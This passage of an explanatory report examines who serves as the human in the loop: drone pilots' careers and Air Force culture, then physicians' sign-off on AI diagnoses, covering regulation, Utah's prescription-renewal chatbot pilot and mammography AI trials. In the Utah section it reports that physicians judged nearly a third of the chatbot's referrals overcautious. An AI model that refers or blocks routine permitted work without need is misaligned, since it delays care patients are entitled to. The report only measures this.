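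Drone pilots' low status affected their careers. *The Glass Ceiling for Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Spinetta, 2013) cites a letter in which two senior senators complained that the share of drone officers promoted to major had fallen from 96 to 78 percent in five years. In other fields, the share was between 91 and 96 percent. Spinetta, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, was more concerned about who became a general. Pilots who reached that rank had almost always commanded a wing, a unit of several squadrons. Fighter pilots had 26 wings to command and drone pilots had one, although drone pilots were the second-largest group of aviators in the service.

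The rules for choosing commanders also favored pilots of crewed aircraft. In 2012, a pilot generally needed 50 hours in the relevant type of crewed aircraft within the previous seven years to compete for command of a wing. Hours in a drone did not count, and the selection board had no category for drones. A fighter pilot who had recently switched to drones could therefore compete for command of a drone wing, but an officer who had flown only drones could not.

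Drone pilots' weaker records also explain some of the gap in promotions. The Air Force had first staffed its drones with pilots who were medically unfit to fly or had not chosen the job, and many had not been outstanding in their earlier units. One commander called his team the "sick, lame, or lazy". Drone pilots also lost time to retraining and security checks, as one complained in Military Times' *RPA pilots in demand but losing out* (2013). A board can promote such officers less often without any prejudice against drones. But the Air Force had decided whom to send, so the weak records were partly a result of drone work's low status.

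The promotion gap closed once drone pilots had their own career field. GAO found in *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) that, from 2013, drone pilots were promoted at rates generally similar to those of other pilots, and Air Force officials credited the new field with producing stronger candidates. GAO's finding covers ranks well below general, so it does not show whether Spinetta's bottleneck also disappeared.

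People outside the Air Force also ranked drone pilots below those who fought in person. In February 2013 the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, created the Distinguished Warfare Medal for people such as drone pilots and cyber specialists who had affected a battle from a distance. It ranked above the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart. Veterans' groups and members of Congress protested that remote service should not rank above risking one's life or being wounded, and Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, cancelled the medal within two months. He replaced it with a small device worn on existing medals. Most of the protesters had no job to protect from drones, so their objection had more to do with identity, and what makes someone a warrior, than with occupational interest.

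### Identity, budgets or war?

The Air Force's history does not neatly fit the popular story of fighter pilots resisting drones. Thomas Ehrhard, an assistant to the service's chief of staff, traced its drone programmes, many of them secret, back to the 1950s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big UAV Lie, Demolished* reported that his history overturned the claim of traditional resistance, since the Air Force had contributed two-thirds of the total investment. When Ehrhard presented the study, the magazine noted that he described interest in drones as "a cyclical phenomenon", with periods of enthusiasm followed by decline. He was not neutral, since he worked for the Air Force's top general and an institute tied to the service's supporters published his study, but spending is harder to misrepresent than motives.

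The Predator met with both enthusiasm and contempt in the Air Force. General Ronald Fogleman, a fighter pilot who led the service in the mid-1990s, set out to take the Predator from the Army and Navy because he saw a coming gap in aerial reconnaissance, according to the National Security Archive. But when Navy officers briefed the staff who would receive it, the fighter and bomber pilots on that staff laughed, according to Kinney and Rayman, who cite a history of the programme. A service can want an aircraft that many of its members doubt, especially if a rival would otherwise get it.

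Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald try to account for both in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025). They argue that beliefs and each service's idea of itself, as well as cost and performance, shaped which uncrewed weapons the United States bought. Those beliefs included that technology was about to transform war and that Americans would not tolerate casualties. At the book's launch, the Hoover Institution reported, Schneider said that the Air Force had been more likely than other services to adopt uncrewed aircraft, but in a way that served its "core idea about strategic air power".

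On this view, it makes sense that the Air Force flew Predators from Nevada, where pilots could switch from one region to another. This suited a service that wants central control of air power. The Army kept its operators near the troops they worked for. Each arrangement fitted the service's idea of its job, but flying from Nevada also created the signal delay that made landing crews necessary.

Wes Hutto, reviewing *The Hand Behind Unmanned* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, finds its causal argument ambiguous. Schneider and Macdonald credit individuals who championed a technology, but in their own account those people succeeded only when a war created demand for it. It is also hard to say what evidence would count against the argument about identity if it can explain both why the Air Force took up drones and why it neglected them. That argument explains the form that drones took, such as having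 an officer at the controls, better than it explains how many the service bought.

Budgets and civilian pressure better explain the numbers. Springer (2009), in *Army and Air Force Unmanned Air Reconnaissance*, concluded that intervention by civilian leaders had done most to shape both services' drones. Springer, a career Air Force maintenance officer, found that the service's leaders had resisted spending more than a certain amount on drones because they thought other missions would suffer. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, dismissed the Air Force's two top leaders in 2008, mainly over its handling of nuclear weapons but partly, according to press accounts, over drones. Springer thought their replacements removed the resistance. He also judged the two services' drone systems equally effective overall, so neither had clearly chosen the wrong way to operate them.

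Money and identity are hard to separate here, because leaders decide which missions to fund. Spinetta points out that the Air Force halved its planned purchases of Reapers in 2012 while treating the crewed F-35 fighter as a top priority. A general who expected to fight China might have done the same even if he didn't care whether aircraft had pilots on board, since a slow drone would not survive long against modern air defences. But Spinetta also recalls General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the Air Force's bombers in the 1950s. LeMay said that missiles would become reliable only after long experience in the field, but he consistently put them last on his list for funding, which kept anyone from gaining that experience. Thomas White, the general who overruled him, had spent much of his career as an attaché and had never been a bomber pilot.

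### Do troops want a pilot overhead?

Soldiers on the ground may also prefer a pilot in the cockpit, which would give the Air Force a reason unrelated to its own pilots' careers. In 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider surveyed about 450 people who direct or help to direct air strikes, hoping they would be less biased than pilots because their jobs did not depend on either kind of aircraft. Some respondents wanted a pilot who shared their danger. In scenarios with a high risk to both aircrew and ground troops, 63 percent preferred a crewed aircraft. When the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high, almost 90 percent did.

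Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, replied that most respondents probably had little experience with armed drones. They knew of only one case in Iraq and Afghanistan in which an American drone had killed or wounded US troops by mistake, against dozens involving crewed aircraft. They conceded that crewed aircraft were more numerous, so the raw counts don't give the risk per strike. They also questioned the benefit of having the pilot in danger, since the risk of being shot down gives a pilot a reason to stay away, while a drone pilot can come closer.

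Macdonald and Schneider (2018) answered in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* that they wanted to explain people's preferences, not to show that those preferences were correct. They had also tested whether experience mattered, and respondents who had controlled armed drones in combat did not differ significantly from the rest. Those with more contact with drone pilots were about twice as likely to prefer drones or have no preference, but this could have been chance (p = 0.11). The average respondent had worked with drones only 20 percent of the time, and the researchers recruited people through other respondents, so the sample may not represent controllers in general.

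Nine military authors, including experienced Predator and Reaper pilots, then criticized the survey's methods in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). They pointed out that some of those surveyed were observers who were not certified to direct air strikes. About half of the Marine Corps' controllers were aircrew from crewed aircraft, which undermined the claim that they were unbiased. The survey also ended before the heaviest fighting against Islamic State. In the Libyan city of Sirte, more than 70 percent of Reaper strikes hit targets so close to friendly troops that the ground commander had to explicitly accept the risk.

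Those strikes show that controllers would trust a Reaper with their lives, but not that they preferred it to a crewed aircraft with an equally small missile. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that a fighter's bombs were often too large for such targets. Several of them were also defending their own profession. Their best point is that the survey did not compare a person with a machine, because the controller speaks to a human pilot either way and the main difference is the pilot's location. So even if the survey was right about what troops wanted, it did not justify landing a Predator by hand, because a soldier miles from the runway would never notice how it landed.

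### Drones that fly beside fighters

Software does nearly all the flying in the Air Force's newest drones. In 2024 the service chose Anduril and General Atomics, the maker of the Predator, to develop its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters. Both companies' prototypes, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, flew in 2025. Anduril designed its aircraft to take off and land at the push of a button. The F in the names stands for fighter, a label the Air Force had not given to a drone before.

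In the Air Force's plans, the pilot of a nearby fighter assigns the drones tasks, such as searching an area or firing at a target, and software determines how to carry them out. Kinney and Rayman predicted in War Room that computers would fly individual aircraft while people directed groups of them, and that this would make it less clear what a pilot is. They also quoted the analyst Paul Scharre, who blamed "cultural resistance" in the Air Force for slow progress on letting one person control several aircraft. By 2026 the Air Force had accepted the idea, at least where that person is a fighter pilot.

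The new drones fit Schneider and Macdonald's argument well, since they keep the fighter pilot at the centre of air combat and give him subordinates. There is also a military reason for this arrangement, because an enemy can jam a satellite link to Nevada more easily than a short-range link between two aircraft, and a pilot flying alongside the drones may understand the fight better. But a fighter pilot under attack is busy, and a controller in the back of a larger aircraft might have more attention to spare.

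Pentagon policy does not settle who the human in the loop should be. Its directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement does not mention pilot qualifications. The Air Force could compare pilots with trained controllers by having both command the same drones in the same exercises. Nobody made such a comparison between officers and sergeants when the Predator was new.

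## Who requires a physician to approve a machine's diagnosis, and why?

The Pentagon's directive does not specify who the human in the loop should be, but in medicine it is usually a physician. No single authority decided this; device regulators, licensing laws, insurers, courts, hospitals and professional societies each create a reason for a physician to approve a machine's diagnosis, so removing one reason may not end the practice.

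### Six reasons to sign one chest X-ray

If a program finds nothing wrong on a chest X-ray at an American hospital, a radiologist, a physician who specialises in reading medical images, will normally still look at the X-ray and sign a report. A physician's review of a machine's result is called an overread.

One reason a physician must approve a machine's diagnosis is the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical software. The agency clears each program for a stated use, which in radiology is usually to assist a clinician. In February 2026, for example, it cleared a Qure.ai program that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *Qure.ai's Chest X-Ray Reporting Tool Receives Additional FDA Clearances* (2026). Qure.ai would need a new authorisation to sell the program as a replacement for the radiologist. But the FDA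 regulates devices and leaves the practice of medicine to the states, so its clearance restricts the manufacturer more than the hospital.

State licensing laws restrict hospitals. They let only licensed people diagnose disease and assume those people will be human, as the law firm Quarles points out in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Federal law is stricter about mammograms, or breast X-rays, and requires a qualified physician to interpret every one.

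Payment rules are another reason to require a physician. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, pays one fee for taking an X-ray and another for interpreting it. It pays the second only if a physician interprets the image and writes a report. If the program reported the woman's X-ray without a physician, nobody could collect that fee.

If the program misses a patient's tumour, she might sue. A radiologist who signed the report is an obvious defendant, with a duty to the patient and malpractice insurance. If nobody signed, the hospital, the doctor who ordered the X-ray and the software company could blame one another. Seth writes in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that software companies explicitly disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. A hospital may therefore want a signature even if it believes the program is as accurate as the radiologist. The signature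 settles who pays for a mistake, but it prevents mistakes only if fear of a lawsuit makes the radiologist read the X-ray more carefully.

Medicare requires hospitals to have a radiologist supervise their X-ray services, but the radiologist only has to interpret the tests that the hospital's medical staff think need a specialist. Whoever interprets a test must sign the report, so an emergency physician's signature might be enough for the woman's X-ray. The rule also lets physicians decide which X-rays to reserve for radiologists, although they have a stake in that decision.

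Professional guidance is one of the six reasons, even though a society such as the American College of Radiology can't make law. Lawyers can cite its standards as evidence of what a careful physician would have done, so a hospital that ignores them takes a legal risk.

These requirements also support one another. A company has little reason to seek authorisation for a program that works alone if nobody will pay for its readings, and insurers have little reason to create a fee before such a program exists. Software that still requires a physician's signature is easier to sell. Aidoc's First Read, for instance, drafts chest X-ray reports but leaves final approval to the radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*.

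### Diagnoses without a signature

The best-known American exception is an eye test that the FDA authorised in April 2018. The program, then called IDx-DR and now LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic damage, which can lead to blindness. Its diagnosis is autonomous, meaning that people use it without a physician's review. Keen's *Automation, not replacement* explains that the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

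The program's maker tested it on 900 people with diabetes, but no known diabetic eye disease, at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a short training course. Experts at an independent centre in Wisconsin then judged the same eyes from more detailed images. Among the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the program caught 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87 percent. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 90 percent. Both figures exceeded the targets of 85 and 82.5 percent set before the trial.

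The program still missed 25 people who needed a specialist. A specialist who examined everyone might have missed fewer, but many patients were unlikely to see one. The FDA noted that about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year. Many of them did visit a primary care clinic, where the program could give them a result immediately. Requiring an eye specialist to review the images would have removed much of this benefit, because the clinics did not have one.

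The test also threatened few physicians' incomes. Eye specialists lost some routine examinations, which many patients were skipping anyway, but gained referrals. Other obstacles were removed later. Medicare began paying for autonomous eye tests in 2021, and the company took out malpractice insurance to cover the program's errors. The FDA has since authorised rival tests.

The Lithuanian company Oxipit won European clearance in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist and leaves any that might be abnormal to one. Radiologists had resisted such programs for several years, according to The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. Keen gives ChestLink's precision in identifying normal X-rays as 99.9 percent, so about one in 1,000 of the X-rays it clears is abnormal. That share would be higher at a hospital where more patients are ill.

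A single authorisation may change little in practice, as European breast screening shows. Two people read each mammogram there, although about 97 percent are normal. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that can report clearly normal mammograms by itself. A monitoring system tracks the software's performance at each site and returns all the work to radiologists if the results drift outside set limits. Radiologists would therefore be out of the loop for a normal mammogram but on the loop for the system as a whole. Vara does not expect immediate adoption, because screening guidelines do not yet provide for software that reports alone.

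In 1998, two decades before the eye test, the FDA approved AutoPap, a system that ranked cervical smears by how likely they were to be abnormal. Laboratories could file up to a quarter of the slides, those with the lowest scores, as normal without anyone looking at them. Cytotechnologists, laboratory staff trained to find abnormal cells, normally screened every slide. AutoPap replaced some of their work, while pathologists, who are physicians, continued to review the abnormal slides. This may have made the system easier for physicians to accept.

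In all these exceptions, a specialist still gets the abnormal results. But no one reviews the cases that the machine classifies as normal, so measuring its miss rate requires rechecking some of them. If 3,000 rechecked X-rays showed no missed disease, the rule of three would put the upper limit on that rate at about one in 1,000.

### The radiologists' letter

In June 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA not to allow autonomous AI in their field until radiologists had more experience with supervised AI. They argued that programs often perform poorly on new groups of patients or unfamiliar equipment, and that nobody had a reliable way to monitor them over time. They also wanted companies to test each program at several sites.

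The societies supported their case with a survey by the American College of Radiology, reported in Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI* (2020). In the survey, only 30 percent of radiologists used AI in clinical practice. Of those, 93 percent said its results were inconsistent, and 95 percent said they would not use it without a physician checking its reading.

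These answers deserve some weight, because radiologists see how a program behaves on their own scanners and patients. But the programs they were using had been designed as assistants, so the radiologists' refusal to let them work alone was sensible but is weak evidence about programs designed to do so. The word "inconsistent" also doesn't show how often the programs were wrong. And because the survey asked radiologists whether a program could work without them, their professional interests may have influenced their answers.

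Later surveys have similar limits. *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology* reports that the European Society of Radiology invited 27,700 members to take a survey about AI in 2022, and only 2.5 percent did. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 33 of 65 radiologists trusted a program that looks for bleeding in the brain when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. A radiologist who trusts a second opinion only when it agrees will catch few errors with it. However, only a third of the radiologists thought the program found most cases of bleeding, so their distrust may have been justified. Finding out would require checking who was right when they disagreed.

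The societies' other positions are better evidence of their motives. *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* (Ridley) reports that they were willing to accept autonomous programs that looked for extra problems, such as osteoporosis in a patient scanned after an accident. These programs would add to radiologists' findings without replacing any of their readings, so the exception suited the societies' interests. There is also a safety argument for it, because a patient whose osteoporosis the program misses is usually no worse off than without the program.

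But the societies also opposed looser rules for AI that only assists radiologists, asking the government in 2021 to reject a proposal to exempt such programs from review before sale (American College of Radiology, *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software*, 2021). A profession that cared only about protecting its work would have had little reason to object to tools that made the work easier. The FDA, which does not depend on radiology fees, turned down a similar request in April 2026, citing variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). The societies had raised much the same concerns in 2020.

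### Replacing radiologists in New York

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, took the opposite view at a forum on 25 March 2026. He said that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. He proposed that AI read images first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones, which he thought could produce "major savings" in breast screening. The trade publication Radiology Business reports that he asked other hospital chiefs whether there was any reason not to push to change New York's regulations. Changing the state's rules would not be enough for mammograms, because federal law also requires a physician.

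David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network north of the city, told the forum that his AI was "actually better than human beings". He said that for women not at high risk, a negative result was wrong only about three times in 10,000. That rate is low partly because most of these women do not have cancer. Screening finds roughly five cancers per 1,000 women, so a program that called every mammogram normal would be wrong about 50 times in 10,000. If Lubarsky's figure counts every missed cancer, his program misses about 6 percent of cancers. That would be a good result, but some missed cancers are found only years later, and he did not give a comparable figure for his radiologists.

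Radiologists were furious. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only readings "would immediately result in patient harm and death". He gave no data, and his prediction is hard to reconcile with ChestLink, which Keen describes as already in clinical use. He also said that hospitals would happily cut costs at patients' expense if the law allowed it. His warning about financial motives is fair, but it also applies to radiologists, who have fees to protect.

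Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, questioned the savings. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a report from a radiology conference, he said that radiologists' labour made up less than 1 percent of a $9.2 billion budget, so replacing all of them would not close the $1.2 billion deficit the department expects within four years. He was right, but 1 percent of the budget is $92 million a year, and a public hospital system could do a lot with even half of that.

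In Delve's *For AI to reshape radiology, policymakers need to act*, Canadian radiologist Khashayar Rafat Zand estimates how much income his colleagues might lose. In his example, the government orders 25,000 chest X-rays a year for visa applicants and pays radiologists about $10 to read each one. If software handled the normal X-rays and a person earned 50 cents for signing each one, radiologists' income from this work would fall from $250,000 to about $15,000. His estimate of the public saving leaves out the software company's fee, which would add about $25,000 at the $1 per normal X-ray he suggests, but the saving would still be large.

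Software companies have interests on both sides. A company that sells an autonomous program gains when the rules stop requiring a radiologist. Seth, who defended radiologists' judgement in his reply to Katz, is an executive at Rad AI, whose interests may differ if its customers are radiologists.

A shortage of radiologists complicates the argument. Keen reports that their annual turnover in the United States rose from 5.3 percent in 2013 to 8.5 percent in 2022, and that about 19 percent of Europe's radiologists will retire within five years. The time it took to interpret outpatient scans in the United States more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Radiologists with more work than they can finish have less reason to fear for their jobs, which makes their warnings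 more credible. But the shortage also raises their pay, which automation could lower. As with skipped eye examinations, a program that makes slightly more mistakes than a radiologist could still do patients more good than a report that arrives too late.

### Is an X-ray a diagnosis?

Some radiologists think their colleagues are defending the wrong work. At a debate in December 2025, Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania argued that a chest X-ray "is not for diagnosis" but only a data point, like a white blood cell count. Pathologists do not confirm each count a machine produces. For X-rays taken with portable machines, he wanted AI to report where the patient's tubes and lines are, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether a lung has collapsed.

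His opponent, Warren Gefter, replied that current programs were not accurate or reliable enough. Carey, in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, reports one of Gefter's examples, in which a program described an artificial hip on a chest X-ray. Amy Hong, who judged the debate, had led a study that found unsupported statements in up to 20 percent of AI-written reports.

Gefter and Jha disagreed less than this suggests. Gefter accepted that AI does well at narrow tasks, such as identifying normal X-rays or screening for tuberculosis where doctors are scarce, and Jha's three items are also narrow tasks. If a patient in intensive care has an X-ray every morning to check a breathing tube, the physician wants a measurement, so the X-ray is closer to a data point. When a woman has her first X-ray for a persistent cough, nobody knows what to look for, and the reader has to consider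 her history as well as the image, which is closer to making a diagnosis. A single rule for all chest X-rays will therefore probably be too strict for some or too lax for others.

Jha's position appears to go against his profession's interest, which makes it more credible. In Abbott's terms, he was giving up jurisdiction over a task instead of defending it. But he also expected AI to change radiologists' work without reducing it, with quality control as their new role.

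### New laws for and against the signature

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, sponsored by the state's medical association, took effect in January 2025. Health insurers may use AI to process requests for treatment, but only a physician or another qualified professional may refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Software may still approve a request by itself. There is a good reason to require a professional for the other decisions, since a mistake in one of them would hurt the patient. Physicians also lose income when insurers refuse to pay for treatment, so their interests and their patients' largely coincide here. However, the law sets no minimum time for the review, so an insurer could comply with a very quick one.

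Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and some supporting tasks, but a program may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers, many of whose members compete with the banned products, backed the law. Supporters also worried about chatbots giving dangerous advice to people in distress. The law addresses that danger only partly, because someone in distress can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot not sold as therapy.

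Utah has tried removing the physician from prescription renewals, though not from diagnosis. The company Doctronic proposed this to a state office that can temporarily waive laws for AI products. Doctronic's chatbot asks patients about their health and checks that they have a valid prescription. It can then renew any of 191 common drugs for up to 90 days, but it may not start a patient on a new drug or prescribe controlled substances.

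The pilot went live in January 2026 and has three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, physicians review renewals soon after the chatbot issues them, and in the third, they check a random sample. If the pilot succeeds, it would move physicians from in the loop to on the loop. The pilot was still in the first phase in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

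In the first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported 97 percent of the recommended renewals. Out of 1,000 requests, the chatbot would recommend 720 renewals, the first physician would question about 65 of them, and both physicians would question about 22. The chatbot sent the other 28 percent of requests to a physician, who found nearly a third of these referrals overcautious.

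The 97 percent figure overstates the chatbot's agreement with physicians because the chatbot had two chances to match one. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent evaluation. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement with physicians does not by itself show that a program is safe to use alone. A physician working from the same questionnaire could miss the same problem.

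In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. Doctronic said in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. If that is true, a fair test would compare the chatbot with how physicians actually work rather than with the board's ideal.

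The board also accused the state of letting financial motives override safety. State officials refused to suspend the pilot and denied having any financial interest in it (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). Doctronic does have a financial interest, and it also sells $39 video visits with its own physicians. The board's members belong to professions that would lose control over refills. Pharmacists have a rival claim to the task. One argument for them in *Drug Topics* (2026) was that a pharmacist, unlike the chatbot, can measure the blood pressure of a patient who needs a refill of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug.

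The pilot's terms separate a physician's signature from professional responsibility. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a Doctronic physician can be the named prescriber for renewals without ever speaking to the patient, and the state agrees not to discipline the physician merely for that. Patients can still sue the company. This arrangement may be fairer than blaming a physician who had no chance to intervene, but in the later phases a physician's name on a prescription will not mean that a physician has checked it.

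The agreement's first year ended in October 2026, and it allowed one extension of up to a year. The FDA, which oversees AI that directly affects medical care, could also intervene but has signalled that it does not plan to, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). But since January 2026, Oregon has prohibited any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title.

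## Does a physician's review make a machine's diagnosis more accurate?

A physician who checks a program's diagnosis can correct its mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right or agree with it when it is wrong. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in breast screening, where the scans are standardised, huge numbers of women take part and later records show many of the cancers that everyone missed.

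A hospital can have scans read in four ways: by a physician alone, by a physician who sees an AI program's output, by the program alone, or by the program first, with physicians reading only the scans it does not clear. If a physician must sign every result, the last two are not allowed. To find out whether that rule makes diagnoses more accurate, researchers have to compare physicians who use AI with AI that works without them.

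Most trials compare physicians who use AI with physicians who don't. These trials can show whether a program is worth buying but not what the physician adds, because a very accurate program could produce a good result even if most of the physicians' changes to its diagnoses were for the worse.

### Why trials rarely let the program work alone

The signature rule is one obstacle to answering this question, much as the two-pilot rule prevents the flights that would test it. Some procedures also can't be done without a doctor, so the machine can't be tested alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial of a program that marks suspicious growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The program raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40 to 55 percent, but a doctor still had to steer the instrument.

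Researchers can also run a program on old scans. But if only the program finds a scan suspicious, the researchers may not know whether the woman had cancer, because nobody recalled her for more tests at the time.

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD partly solved this problem. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists and a program read each mammogram separately, and a panel of radiologists discussed any scan that one of the three had flagged. The researchers could then work out what each reader would have found alone. In 2023 they reported that AI alone was on par with two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie. But "AI alone" meant that only the program's flags sent scans to the panel, so physicians still reviewed every suspected cancer.

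### The Swedish randomised trial

The best evidence that AI helps radiologists comes from another Swedish study, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. In 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI program first gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read the high-risk scans, and one read the rest, about 90 percent of the total. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

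The first analysis covered 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, about 20 percent more than the 5.1 in the control group, and had 44 percent less reading to do. The difference in detection narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). According to Sánchez, the gap widened to 6.4 against 5.0 in the full trial and was clearly significant.

Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the patient, so a fall in interval cancers, which appear between screenings, is a better sign of benefit than a rise in detections. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12 percent fewer, but the true effect could range from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided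 in advance to accept up to 20 percent more, so they could conclude that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. It also detected a larger share of all cancers, 80.5 percent against 73.8, without more false alarms.

These results make a good case for dropping the second radiologist on most scans. They provide little evidence about dropping the only radiologist, because at least one read every mammogram in both groups. Other programs may also get weaker results than these. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies of about a million screenings and found that AI-supported reading detected practically the same number of cancers as two radiologists.

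### A thousand scans

To see what a review can add, suppose that 10 of 1,000 scans show cancer, which is more than usual in screening but keeps the numbers easy. A program flags 8 of the 10 cancers and 40 of the 990 healthy scans. It clears the other 952 scans, two of which show cancer. A radiologist working alone is just as accurate, catching 80 percent of cancers and wrongly flagging 4 percent of healthy scans.

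If the radiologist reviews the cleared scans, then

cancers added = cancers the program missed × share of those that the radiologist catches.

The radiologist catches 80 percent of all cancers, but the formula uses the share caught among cancers the program missed. If human and machine errors are unrelated, that share is also 80 percent, and the review catches 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 more cancers. If the radiologist misses the same faint tumours as the program, the review catches no more. Either way, the radiologist wrongly flags 4 percent of the 950 healthy scans in this group, adding 38 false alarms.

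Reviewing the 48 flagged scans has the opposite effect. The radiologist dismisses about 38 of the 40 false alarms, but may dismiss real cancers too.

| Radiologist reviews | If errors are unrelated | If both miss the same cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 952 cleared scans | 1.6 cancers added, 38 false alarms added | No cancers added, 38 false alarms added |
| 48 flagged scans | 38 false alarms removed, 1.6 cancers lost | 38 false alarms removed, no cancers lost |

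Overlapping errors therefore make it pointless to review cleared scans but safe to review flagged ones. (If the same harmless shadows also fooled both, the review would change nothing at all.)

In this example, the gains and losses from reviewing all 1,000 scans cancel out in both columns, leaving 8 cancers found and 40 false alarms. A radiologist who ignores the program and always has the final word performs exactly as well as one without a program. The hospital could instead recall every woman whom either the radiologist or the program flags. If their errors were unrelated, it would then find 9.6 cancers but also recall 78 healthy women.

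The radiologist and the program can do better together than either does alone, without such a trade-off, only if the radiologist overrules the program mainly when it is wrong. No general formula can guarantee this. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules that turn a human's and a machine's probability estimates into a yes or no. It proves that any rule that doesn't almost always follow the same one of the two will sometimes do worse than the less accurate one. People can still gain from working with a machine, but they need to know something about how its errors relate to their own. The theorem does allow an arrangement in which either the person or the machine steps in only in obvious cases.

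### What radiologists find in scans the program cleared

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) measured what this kind of review adds in practice, following about 462,000 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. Radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use software from the Berlin company Vara. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled women for further tests at about the same rate.

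The study was not randomised, and some radiologists used Vara's software mainly for the scans it had classified as normal. The researchers, some of whom worked for Vara, corrected for this statistically.

In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 scans as normal, and radiologists read them anyway. They recalled 1,905 of the women for more tests and found 20 cancers. For every 1,000 scans tagged as normal, they recalled about 12 women and found 0.13 cancers, or 94 false alarms for each cancer. Reading a normal scan took 39 seconds on average, so even reading each scan only once took about 84 hours per cancer found.

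This is close to the worst case in the example, where a review of cleared scans adds only false alarms. But the radiologists might have found more cancers if they hadn't seen the "normal" tag. The software also rated 107,164 scans in the control group as normal, and radiologists found 25 cancers among them, or 0.23 per 1,000. The difference could be due to chance, or to which scans radiologists chose to read without the software. These figures also exclude cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

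Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the cleared scans. Detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, instead of 17.6 percent, and recalls would have fallen by 15 percent. Radiologists would have had 57 percent less to read.

A Spanish trial then tested this arrangement on 31,301 women, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The trial was paired, so the researchers applied both strategies to the same women. Under the AI strategy, radiologists read only about a third of the scans, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by almost 15 percent, more than the researchers had been willing to accept. According to the trial's abstract,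 reproduced by cancer.fr, both increases came from ordinary mammograms, while the rates stayed stable with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional version of the scan.

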